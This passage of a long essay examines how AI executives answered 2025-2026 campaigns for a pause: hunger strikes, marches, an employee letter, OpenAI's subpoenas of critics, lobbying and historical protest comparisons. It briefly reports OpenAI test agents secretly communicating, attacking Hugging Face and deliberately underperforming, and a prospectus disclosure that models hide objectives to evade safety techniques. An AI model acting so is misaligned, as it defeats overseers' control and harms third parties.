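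The proposal was also hard to check. Altman and Brockman suggested setting limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. OpenAI calculates its perplexity figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

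### Accusations of hype and self-interest

Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic's warnings had brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (shaping rules to suit one's own company). Others have called talk of extinction a distraction from present harms. Such criticism puts pressure on companies to say less about catastrophic risk.

Sceptics had called the 2023 statement hype, and the charge came up again in 2026. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto described one reading of Amodei's September essay as "this is a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" (Anthropic's first sale of shares to the public). Quartz also said the January essay read partly as a "positioning statement". In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, the blogger saanyaojha replied that Amodei seemed to feel a genuine obligation to describe what he saw coming.

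The delays are better evidence against the charge of advertising than anyone's impression of Amodei's sincerity, because companies don't usually hold back a product to advertise it. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But he and OpenAI were both describing their own sacrifices, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the models would have been ready sooner.

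Meta's leaders have given versions of the distraction argument. In 2024 Zuckerberg said that Meta focused more on the risks it could see today, and the company's president of global affairs at the time compared the debate to a "moral panic". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed existential worries as "complete B.S." His reason was that nobody had even the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He was answering the worries as well as insulting them, but his answer depends on what AI can do, and AI could do far more by the summer of 2026.

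The charge of regulatory capture has more merit. Amodei wrote that companies could coordinate a slower pace "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and he supported three bills to tighten controls on technology exports, including an 18-month ban on selling some advanced Nvidia chips to China, which would hold back Chinese competitors. But the waiting period he proposed would restrict the companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic. A rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still reduce the danger, so his commercial interest doesn't settle whether the warning is honest.

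Governments can do much more harm to a company than commentators can. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Nolan, a federal court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech. In September an appeals court still upheld the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk.

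That dispute was about how the government could use AI, not about extinction, but it showed AI executives the risks of defying the administration. Amodei published his call for a slowdown anyway. Trump rejected the call, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

Some people also mocked the executives for admitting the danger. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) responded to the November essay by sarcastically wishing that someone could do something about it. The criticism has some merit because Altman runs one of the companies that could slow down, but ridicule also punishes executives for speaking candidly.

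### Testing the causes of the change

At least six things could have prompted the stronger language of 2026: the Hugging Face breach, faster progress in AI, pressure from staff, the elections, Anthropic's share sale and the campaigns. Some of the statements came before some of these developments, so those developments can't have prompted them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 January | Amodei publishes "The Adolescence of Technology" |
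| 1 June | Anthropic confidentially submits a draft share prospectus |
| By 10 June | Amodei publishes "Policy on the AI Exponential" |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| Early September | An Anthropic researcher resigns and warns the public |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" |
| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus becomes public |
| Early November | Democrats win sweeping victories in the midterm elections |
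| Mid-November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| 30 November | Amodei publishes his second essay on pacing, and Altman and Brockman publish theirs |

La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* reports that about 1,200 AI agents, which were supposed to work separately in an OpenAI cybersecurity test, found an unauthorised way to communicate. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some helped the others by running experiments that hurt their own chances in the test.

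The breach could explain Amodei's move from warning about the danger to proposing a slower pace, and he says it was one of the reasons. It can't have caused the warnings that came before it. Amodei had already written his January essay, and his *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already compared political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. OpenAI had raised the possibility of slowing the whole field in November 2025.

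He also names faster progress in AI as a reason, but that and the breach both date from that summer, so the timing doesn't show which influenced him more. His explanation for changing his mind is coherent. In 2023, he writes, a pause "made little sense" because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. By 2026 they could study those problems directly. The explanation also suits him, since it means he was right both to refuse a pause in 2023 and to slow down now.

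Progress alone probably didn't change executives' minds, because Zuckerberg could see the same technology and was still complaining in July 2026 about rivals who talked of doom. Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported Amodei soon after his September essay, but they were responding to him, so their agreement doesn't count as three independent reactions to better AI.

Staff had pressed for a slowdown before Amodei's essay appeared. He took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from a letter that he and many AI employees signed in July, and his essay links to it. A few days before the essay, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". A colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. Coxon's resignation is more likely to have affected the timing and reception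 of Amodei's proposal than its content, since a promise to let outside evaluators into the company would presumably take longer than a few days to prepare. The July letter is a more plausible influence on the content.

The election results can't explain the September essay, though Amodei may have anticipated them. They could help explain why his November essay was about legislation, because by then Congress was more likely to pass some.

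The share sale is harder to rule out. Anthropic announced its draft prospectus before the breach and more than three months before Amodei called for a slowdown, so he could have been thinking of investors throughout. But it's unclear what those investors wanted to hear. A frightening essay might make a company look powerful, but SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* argues that analysts could punish Anthropic for being too cautious if OpenAI released a better chatbot. Amodei's second essay came after the initial offering, so it can't have been meant to sell it, although the company still had a share price to protect. Anthropic's listing also doesn't explain why Hassabis supported the proposal, since he works for a competitor that has been publicly traded for years.

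Campaigners marched in London in February and San Francisco in July, before Amodei changed his position in September 2026, so they could have influenced him. But they had been asking for a pause since 2023 and he had refused throughout, so their demand alone can't explain why he changed his position then. He doesn't list the campaigns among his reasons, but this is weak evidence against their influence because executives rarely credit their opponents. Campaigners may also have influenced him indirectly by making staff, voters or politicians more worried.

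The sequence counts against the idea that campaigns silenced these executives. Amodei became more outspoken in a year of marches and open letters, and Altman reversed much of his earlier softening. They might have said even more without the pressure, but nothing in the record suggests it.

### A warning required by law

A company that sells shares in the United States has to tell investors what could go wrong. Anthropic used 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus to describe these risks, while SpaceX used 38 of more than 250, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, shows that Anthropic's risk section is 69,800 words long and Meta's is 15,600.

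A long list of risks is, by itself, weak evidence that a company is being frank. Such lists are common in share offerings, finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Lawyers also have good reason to include every risk they can think of, to avoid lawsuits over omissions. Readers can easily miss one important warning in 93 pages.

The content is more revealing. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* quotes its acknowledgement that people had raised this concern "both within our organization" and outside it. The company also disclosed several problems that make poor advertising:

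- Its models do a growing share of its research, including research on safety, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it.
- Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result".
- The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic accident.

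Anthropic added that it might be losing the ability to check its own product. A company that only wanted to sound powerful would have had little reason to say so. The economic models are about this kind of unfavourable fact, and here the law gave Anthropic a reason to disclose it.

The law also shaped what the warning covered. A prospectus describes dangers to an investment, so Anthropic explained that a serious accident could damage its reputation, bring stricter regulation and hurt its business. A few pages away from admissions that were unusually frank for an AI company, its founders bolstered their position by telling prospective shareholders that they had started the company largely to help the world enjoy AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers".

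Legal duty can't be the full explanation, because it hasn't had the same effect on other companies. Saeri and colleagues read an annual report from every company in their sample and found that 11 of the 13 largest publicly traded developers of general-purpose AI didn't acknowledge misalignment. Some of them are subject to other countries' laws, but Google's parent company and Meta both report to American investors.

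Unlike them, Anthropic had a chief executive who had warned about the danger for years and employees willing to do so under their own names. Before the prospectus became public, the website The State of AI pointed out that one of these employees, an alignment research lead named Hubinger, would be on record contradicting the company if it played down the risk. The website still expected Anthropic's lawyers to describe extinction in milder language, but they used the word "existential" in the prospectus.

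Anthropic's earlier candour probably made a vague prospectus riskier, because any investor who later sued could have quoted the company's own chief executive. OpenAI's lawyers were also working on a share offering in September, according to Semafor. Altman's public statements would give them more to choose from, since they could cite either his remark about "lights out for all of us" or his expectation that the singularity would be manageable.

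## How AI companies have answered the people pressing them

Amodei and Altman wrote their essays for governments, investors and the general public. Campaigners who marched to AI companies' offices or went on hunger strike outside them have mostly received no direct reply. But the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept discussing extinction in interviews.

### The hunger strikes of September 2025

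On 1 September 2025, the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. He gave a security guard a letter asking Amodei for a meeting. He wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives and use its resources to negotiate an international halt, and he wanted Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. Two weeks later the company hadn't publicly responded, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*.

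Michael Trazzi, who later organised the San Francisco marches, began his own fast outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters on 5 September. He asked for much less, only that Hassabis say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if every other major company in the West and China did the same. *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI 'catastrophe'* (Waite, 2025) quotes him as saying he had looked for something that would improve the world and that Hassabis "might actually do, or agree to, in the next couple of weeks".

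Trazzi wrote that a close colleague of Hassabis had passed on the letter. Several researchers from DeepMind and Meta stopped to talk to him, but many more walked past looking at the floor. He ended his strike after about a week, when he fainted and two doctors told him to stop. Denys Sheremet, who had joined him, continued, and Reichstadter lasted 30 days on water, vitamins and electrolytes. UnHerd (2026) reported the following February that the strikes had attracted press coverage but no response from either company.

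The companies' silence could have been defensive, but they also had a practical reason for it. Trazzi started fasting because Reichstadter had, so a company that rewarded one hunger striker with a meeting could expect others. Amodei did give part of the explanation Reichstadter wanted at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. When the editor of The Economist told him that he could just slow down, he replied that he couldn't, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, according to the forum's transcript. He gave a reason for continuing to build AI, but that reply didn't explain why other people should have to accept the risk.

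Some people who shared the strikers' fears disliked the tactic. One of them argued that a hunger strike is designed to make somebody look like a villain for letting another person suffer, which other protests don't necessarily do. Trazzi answered that he hadn't cast Hassabis as a villain and had made a reasonable request. The critic also thought Trazzi had asked for the wrong thing, since the companies would almost certainly never all stop unless the American government made them. He suggested it would be more useful to ask executives to call for the government to do that. A defender of the strike replied that the demand was clever because DeepMind could accept it while giving up almost nothing. But a promise that is so easy to make is weak evidence that the person making it would keep it.

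Google DeepMind did answer a different complaint. On 29 August 2025 PauseAI's British branch published a letter in which 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking a safety pledge. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without details of its safety testing, and had earlier failed to answer a reporter who asked whether it had shared the model with governments. Now a spokesperson said that it had given Britain's AI Security Institute access. The answer was incomplete, because the institute didn't get access until after the release.

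Unlike Trazzi's demand, the complaint about Gemini came from legislators, concerned a promise Google had already made, and could be answered by a spokesperson without committing the company to anything new. So the comparison doesn't show that DeepMind ignored Trazzi because he was fasting. It does fit experimental evidence that people respond better to criticism based on a standard they have already accepted.

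### Hassabis says he would favour a pause

In January 2026, four and a half months after Trazzi began his fast, Emily Chang of Bloomberg interviewed Hassabis at Davos. She asked whether he would advocate for a pause if every other big AI company in the world were willing to pause so that regulation and society could catch up.

"I think so," he said. He said he had always dreamed of scientists collaborating on the last steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task. He wanted an international centre for this, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. But he said a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

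Stop The AI Race (2026) claimed this as a victory, and its organisers wrote "Public pressure works" in their invitation to a protest that March. But *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes the journalist Robert Wright calling it "a pretty easy thing to say", because nobody expected the other companies to agree any time soon.

Hassabis also promised less than Trazzi had asked for. Trazzi wanted him to say that DeepMind would stop, but Hassabis said he thought he would argue in favour of a pause, which he could do without DeepMind stopping.

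There is little evidence that the strike influenced Hassabis. In the exchange that Wright quotes, neither Chang nor Hassabis mentions it. Hassabis said he had already said publicly what he would like to see happen. Before travelling to Davos, he had told a reporter that "it may be a good thing" if AI progressed more slowly, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*.

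The best argument that the strike had influence is that Chang's question was so close to Trazzi's demand. If she got the idea from the campaign, the strike led a journalist to ask Hassabis in public what he hadn't answered in private. But she could easily have thought of the question herself, since competition is the reason executives most often give for not slowing down.

Hassabis's other appearance at Davos better shows how he reacts to public hostility in general. The editor of The Economist asked whether a popular backlash might push governments into doing stupid things. Hassabis called people's fears "kind of reasonable". He said that the industry should produce more clear benefits like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and that a slightly slower pace might be good if companies and countries could coordinate it. Companies facing boycotts also tend to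 talk about their good works, but Hassabis did so while conceding that his critics had a point. An executive can therefore try to improve his industry's image and be fairly candid in the same answer.

Campaigners rewarded Hassabis for his answer to Chang. Wright describes "an online ovation from AI Safety advocates", and the organisers said Hassabis had taken the first step and it was now the turn of Altman, Musk and Amodei. Their route in March passed the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI but not Google DeepMind. The economic models support this approach, because an executive has more reason to be frank if it brings him some relief from pressure. But the next march, in July, ended at Google DeepMind's office.

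Days after that march, Hassabis called for American oversight of frontier AI. He wanted companies to show new models to a standards body 30 days before launch, and suggested they could coordinate a slowdown if the body found major risks. The proposal was detailed enough that he had probably started on it before the march. Semafor mentions a different precedent, a plan by influential researchers for international collaboration and a coordinated delay.

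### The marches of 2026

Stop the AI Race made the same demand of several companies on 21 March 2026: that every chief executive of a major AI company publicly commit to a conditional pause, with independent auditors checking that all of them had really stopped. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported dozens of people outside Anthropic's headquarters. Trazzi said that nearly 200 people marched, and called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Both figures may be right if more people joined along the way.

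The march on 11 July was larger. The San Francisco Chronicle put the crowd at more than 200, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. Hunter's *Photos* (2026) reported "hundreds", and Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reported about 400. Even 400 is tiny compared with the number of people who use these companies' products, so any effect on the companies had to come mostly from news coverage and their own staff's opinions.

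In July, Trazzi led the crowd in chanting expletives about Altman and Amodei. None of the companies directly answered the demand, according to Financial Express. The closest any of them had come to the promise was still the expectation that Anthropic's research institute had expressed.

Some of the marchers cared more about other issues. They complained about rents, layoffs and the environment as well as extinction, and carried signs such as "Stop slop". The range of complaints probably helped the organisers attract a bigger crowd, as advocates of a mass movement would predict, but it also made the demand less clear. An executive watching the march could reasonably have concluded that the crowd wanted less AI in general, and that no promise about frontier models would satisfy it.

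The chants are a small test of whether insults silence executives. Two months after a crowd swore at him outside his office, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He may not have noticed the chants, and he had stronger reasons for the change, including a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents that same month. But the insults didn't stop him from moving towards the crowd's position.

The campaigners then turned to governments. On 17 September, five days after Amodei's essay, they marched from OpenAI to Anthropic and on to City Hall, where they asked San Francisco's mayor and Board of Supervisors to declare a local AI emergency. Trazzi explained that industry leaders had asked the American government to regulate AI and that it had rebuffed them, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). He accepted that their request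 was useful and blamed Washington for refusing it. In October, a protest that KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) describes as nationwide still gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters but demanded regulation from Congress.

Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people at the September march, far fewer than in July. The organisers had arranged it within days and held it on a Thursday morning, so the low turnout doesn't show that people had lost interest. But the companies had little reason to feel more pressure from marchers that month, when Amodei and Altman were speaking more openly than they had for years.

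### When employees ask

The July letter "Pacing the Frontier" got a much warmer reception than the marches. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies eventually signed it, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Amodei signed it too.

The experiments on insider criticism predict this difference, but the employees also asked for less in their letter. The marchers wanted each chief executive to promise to stop if his rivals also stopped. The employees wanted governments and companies to develop ways of slowing AI down, and an executive could support that without saying when he would use them. A fair comparison would need both groups to make the same request, either for a conditional pause or for research into slowing AI down.

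Fortune also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training, "partly in response" to the letter. If the letter did contribute, it achieved more within two months than three years of protests had. But several alarming incidents involving the companies' own models became public that summer, and these gave executives good reason to interrupt training even without a letter. Many of the researchers had also been frightened by the incidents, so the incidents may have affected company policy partly through the staff's worries.

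Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, put a different kind of pressure on the company. He left after four months and lost his stake, because employees had to stay for six months before they owned any of their shares. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This makes his warning hard to dismiss as advertising, which is what sceptics had called the 2023 statement. The website counted more than 115 million views of his post within days, and no march came close to reaching that many people.

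Google gave up Project Maven in 2018 after its staff objected, but employees don't always get their way. In spring 2026 more than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. Union members at DeepMind then voted 98% in favor of seeking recognition for their unions, as part of an effort to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using Google's AI. A spokesperson confirmed that the company had received the unions' letter, according to Fortune (2026).

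Google's staff in 2026 were insiders too, but they wanted their employer to give up a customer. Those who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for something that Amodei already considered sensible and that would also apply to his competitors. Employees therefore seem to have the most influence when their leaders partly agree with them, or when a company can't easily replace them. Their support also helps a chief executive justify himself to investors, because he can say that he risks losing his researchers if he ignores them.

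Outsiders can also press the companies through their employees. Trazzi's letter reportedly reached Hassabis through a colleague, and the marchers in September called on employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to quit and press for international limits. These approaches partly conflict, because an employee who resigns can speak freely and attract attention, as Coxon did, but can no longer pass a letter to the boss or sign the next one.

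### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI responded most harshly to people who were asking for something other than discussion of catastrophic risk. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner and handed him a subpoena from OpenAI demanding documents. Calvin is the general counsel of Encode, a non-profit with three full-time employees that had helped draft SB 53, a California law on AI transparency. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute and the San Francisco Foundation, a charity.

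All the subpoenas were part of OpenAI's legal battle with Musk, a co-founder who was suing over its plan to restructure as a for-profit company. OpenAI suspected him of backing some of its critics. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas after Calvin publicly described his experience that October. The table gives their accounts and that of Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project. It draws on Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, and The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

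| Disputed point | Calvin and Johnston | Kwon |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To intimidate critics and imply that Musk controlled them | To find out whether they were working with OpenAI's competitors |
| Reason for choosing them | They had criticised the restructuring, and Encode had backed SB 53 | Encode had supported Musk in court and hadn't fully disclosed its funding |
| Documents demanded | Calvin's private messages about SB 53, and the Midas Project's contacts with journalists, legislators and former employees | Ordinary evidence for a lawsuit |
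| Delivery by a deputy | Frightening | Standard procedure |
| OpenAI's position on SB 53 | It tried to gut the bill | It only suggested ways to fit the bill with other standards |

Kwon had a better case against Encode than against the Midas Project. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, which gave OpenAI's lawyers reason to ask about a connection, though Encode denied taking money from him. Johnston said the Midas Project had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and had called Musk's management of xAI so bad that it made OpenAI look saintly. Johnston wrote that he would have answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him.

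The breadth of the demands also counts against Kwon, since messages about a state transparency bill have no obvious bearing on whether OpenAI had broken its promises to Musk. Encode refused to hand over anything, and Calvin said in October that OpenAI had not been in touch since. If OpenAI had badly needed the documents, it would probably have pursued them. But it may have given up because its suspicions were weak, which doesn't prove that it had meant to frighten anyone.

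The subpoenas put a strain on their recipients, whatever OpenAI intended. Calvin called it the most stressful period of his professional life. Johnston said that insurance brokers refused to cover the Midas Project after news coverage of its part in the lawsuit, and that making a group uninsurable was one way to limit its speech. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* that Johnston was still criticising the company in later interviews. Calvin also spoke out, but only after the governor had signed SB 53, because he didn't want a fight with OpenAI to distract from the bill. Any group that kept quiet because of the subpoenas would be much harder to find.

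Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the company's conduct "doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his whole career at risk, as Goldman reports. He agreed that Musk was "out to get us" and thought OpenAI had every right to take part in debates on regulation, but he warned that abuses of power result from many borderline choices that nobody objects to. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, suspected that almost no employees knew about the subpoenas, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*. If he was right, employees could restrain the company only after an outsider told them what its lawyers were doing.

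OpenAI's subpoenas are good evidence that an AI company can be hard on its critics, but weak evidence about how companies respond to demands to discuss extinction. OpenAI was defending a restructuring worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware were about to approve or reject. The San Francisco Foundation had complained about the fate of OpenAI's charitable assets, which is unrelated to extinction. The subpoenas also came from a lawsuit brought by a powerful rival, and without that lawsuit OpenAI would have had no easy way to demand the documents.

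SB 53 is the part of the dispute most directly about openness, because it requires companies to report serious safety incidents and share assessments of catastrophic risk with the state. Altman had been warning about AI in public for a decade, so OpenAI was evidently willing to discuss the danger, but it was less willing to let a state decide what it had to disclose.

### Lobbying and political money

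OpenAI's dispute with Encode over SB 53 was also about the contents of the law. While legislators were still negotiating, the company asked the governor's office to treat developers as complying with the state's rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the European Union's code of practice. Consistent rules do make compliance easier for a company that operates in many places, but Calvin argued that this would have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the law's most important requirements.

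Greg Brockman backed Leading the Future, a network of political funds, in the same month as Calvin's subpoena. The network is a response to the prospect of legislation. It would make little sense as a response to a hunger striker who wanted a meeting, or to a march that asked chief executives for a statement about pausing.

This matters more now that the marchers have turned to mayors and Congress. An executive can praise their concerns in an interview while an industry fund spends against the politicians who act on them. Companies may therefore become friendlier towards demands for candour while fighting harder against demands for laws.

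### Why campaigners chose the most candid companies

The hunger strikers went to Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose chief executives were already talking about extreme risks, rather than to Meta, whose leaders were not.

The campaigners chose these companies partly because of what their leaders had said. Reichstadter complained that Anthropic was building technology that its chief executive "acknowledges puts my life at risk". Sheremet cited Hassabis's signature on the 2023 statement and said that anyone who says such a thing should act accordingly. The invitation to the march in March named Altman, Musk and Amodei as its targets but quoted only Amodei, the most forthcoming of the three. Its case against him relied almost entirely on his own statements, including his wish that "we had 5 to 10 years" before very powerful AI arrived.

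A conditional pause also gives campaigners a good reason to begin with the most willing companies. A sympathetic executive gives up little by promising early, and campaigners can then use his promise to embarrass the others, as they did with Hassabis's answer. Campaigners also had more mundane reasons for their choice, since Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all have offices within walking distance of one another in San Francisco, and many of their employees already shared the marchers' concerns.

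An executive who sees Amodei's remarks on a protester's invitation might decide that candour is a mistake and try to sound more like Zuckerberg. Lyon and Maxwell's model gives campaigners a further reason to press other companies, because it predicts that pressure for disclosure works best on companies that the public already distrusts. Amodei does not seem to have been deterred, since he said more about catastrophic risk in 2026 than before. But he had been talking about it for years and had built his company's reputation on doing so, and a leader who has never raised the subject could more easily decide not to start.

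The campaigners' choice of targets also makes their record hard to interpret. Hassabis was probably the chief executive most likely to say yes to Chang's question, with or without a hunger strike. If Trazzi had fasted outside Meta and Zuckerberg had then said he would support a pause, that would have been much better evidence that pressure works. The campaigners will eventually have to press Meta, the harder target, because every other company's promise to pause depends on Meta stopping as well.

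## How far the historical evidence carries over to AI companies

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind, argued in *The Coming Wave* that societies have never held back a technology as useful as AI for long. His examples were mostly technologies that spread through the whole economy, such as the printing press. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, considered these the wrong examples. Individual inventors developed many of them, while a handful of rich companies are building AI, amid rivalry between the United States and China.

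### Harrison's search for better examples

Harrison looked for technologies with similar forces behind them, and similar reasons for restraint, to those of AI. The criteria were who was building each technology, how much profit and strategic advantage it offered, how much its makers could spend on lobbying, whether people feared a catastrophe, and whether a disaster had already shown them the danger. The cases come from six fields: geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet), nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, genetically modified crops, and CFCs (chemicals that damage the ozone layer).

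For each case, Harrison guessed how many percentage points protest had added to the chance of the outcome. The guesses include 30 to 50 points for Europe's halt on new genetically modified crops, 20 to 40 for President Reagan's move towards nuclear arms control, and 10 to 30 for Germany's abandonment of nuclear power. Harrison concluded that protesters can influence governments even when a technology is profitable and strategically important.

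These figures are rough because Harrison spent only a few hours on each case, except for modified crops, the subject of the much longer study *Go Mobilize*. The survey also includes only cases where protest might have worked, so it can't show how often protest works. Harrison revised the original measure after a reader, Jobst Heitzig, pointed out that it exaggerated protest's influence by assuming protest had made each outcome certain.

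The survey's bigger limitation as evidence about defensiveness is that it covers what governments did and little of what companies said. Reagan is an exception. He first suggested that the Soviets had manipulated the protesters, but later told them "I'm with you". Unlike chief executives, though, he had to win elections. The British aerosol industry also dropped its opposition to limits on CFCs after a boycott. Harrison isn't sure that the boycott was the reason, because manufacturers' incentives were changing too. By the mid-1980s, the chemical company DuPont expected to profit from substitutes.

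### The lobbying objection

In a comment on the survey, Mikhail Samin objected that none of these movements had faced companies able to spend "dozens of billions of dollars on lobbying". He also thought governments had not considered any of the technologies uniquely important to their ability to compete, and he compared AI to the railways.

Harrison replied that companies' actual spending matters more than their potential spending, and that technology companies' lobbying was probably no greater than the biotechnology industry's had been. The survey's own figures don't support the second claim. Biotechnology companies spent over $140 million on American lobbying between 1998 and 2003, or about $23 million a year. In response, Samin cited $957 million in American technology lobbying in 2023 alone, although only part of that concerned AI.

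The biotechnology companies spent that $140 million in the United States, where farmers now grow modified crops on more than 70 million hectares, compared with 0.1 million in Europe. The industry hadn't spent that money in Europe, so the activists' victory there doesn't show that protest can overcome lobbying on that scale.

Harrison had a better answer on strategic importance. Some Swedish politicians thought Sweden needed nuclear weapons, and Reagan's security advisers were reluctant to limit America's, but both governments moved towards restraint. Harrison accepted that AI might matter more to governments than nuclear weapons did.

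Samin's objection has become stronger since 2023. Harrison could point out then that OpenAI was worth about $30 billion and Anthropic about $5 billion, far less than the big oil companies. By April 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). In October 2026 CBS News reported that Anthropic's value was likely to exceed $1 trillion. Leading the Future, the network of political funds that Greg Brockman backed, had more than $100 million, not much less than the biotechnology companies spent on lobbying in six years.

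But the objection is about whether campaigners can get laws passed. A large lobbying budget doesn't make executives less willing to talk about extinction, and it could make them more willing if they trust their lobbyists to stop any law that their warnings inspire.

### Why AI leaders can talk more freely

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority before most of the protests began. The heads of the tobacco companies, Exxon, Monsanto and Meta had signed nothing similar about their own products, so they could deny the danger without contradicting themselves. The three AI leaders are more likely to bolster their decision to build AI than to deny the danger, because they have acknowledged the danger but are also committed to building AI. The closest match is Paul Berg's group of biologists, who also warned about the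 risks of their own work. The older industries are a better guide to Zuckerberg, who has never made such an admission.

A company's lawyers may dismiss warnings about AI risk even when its chief executive has signed one. In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company asked the court to exclude testimony from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed the same 2023 statement as Altman. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* reports that OpenAI's lawyers called him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "alarmist". The request alone doesn't show defensiveness, since lawyers routinely try to exclude the other side's experts and the case was about OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business. The judge did bar Russell from discussing extinction, as NTD reports. But calling his views alarmist went further than arguing that they were irrelevant to the case.

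Most of the harm that campaigners fear from AI lies in the future, so companies take less legal risk by admitting it. Nobody can sue over an extinction that hasn't happened, and there would be no survivors to sue if it did. Tobacco companies, by contrast, faced smokers who were already ill, and any admission would have helped those smokers in court.

The harm that AI has allegedly already caused is closer to the tobacco case. A father sued Google in 2026, claiming that its Gemini chatbot had encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and then kill himself, according to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026). The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes a case in which the plaintiffs say OpenAI knew that ChatGPT's humanlike design encouraged people to rely on it instead of human support. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) quotes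 a journalist who called one ruling on chatbots AI's "Big Tobacco Moment". An executive who admitted that the company's chatbot could push a vulnerable person towards suicide would help these plaintiffs, so even executives who are frank about extinction might be guarded about suicide.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, thinks AI companies talk about distant catastrophes to distract politicians from discrimination and deepfakes. He writes for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making. In his account, tobacco companies protected themselves differently, by calling for more research. He notes that an American government document from 2016 and a European one from 2021 didn't mention societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission repeated the wording of the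 extinction statement, and seconds later praised the industry's voluntary rules.

The timing shows that politicians took up the subject, but it doesn't show that executives raised it as a distraction. ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime, and many of the statement's signatories had no AI product to protect. Still, if Kayser-Bril is right, companies are happy to meet campaigners' demands for more talk of extinction. Executives would then be defensive mainly when they discuss present harms.

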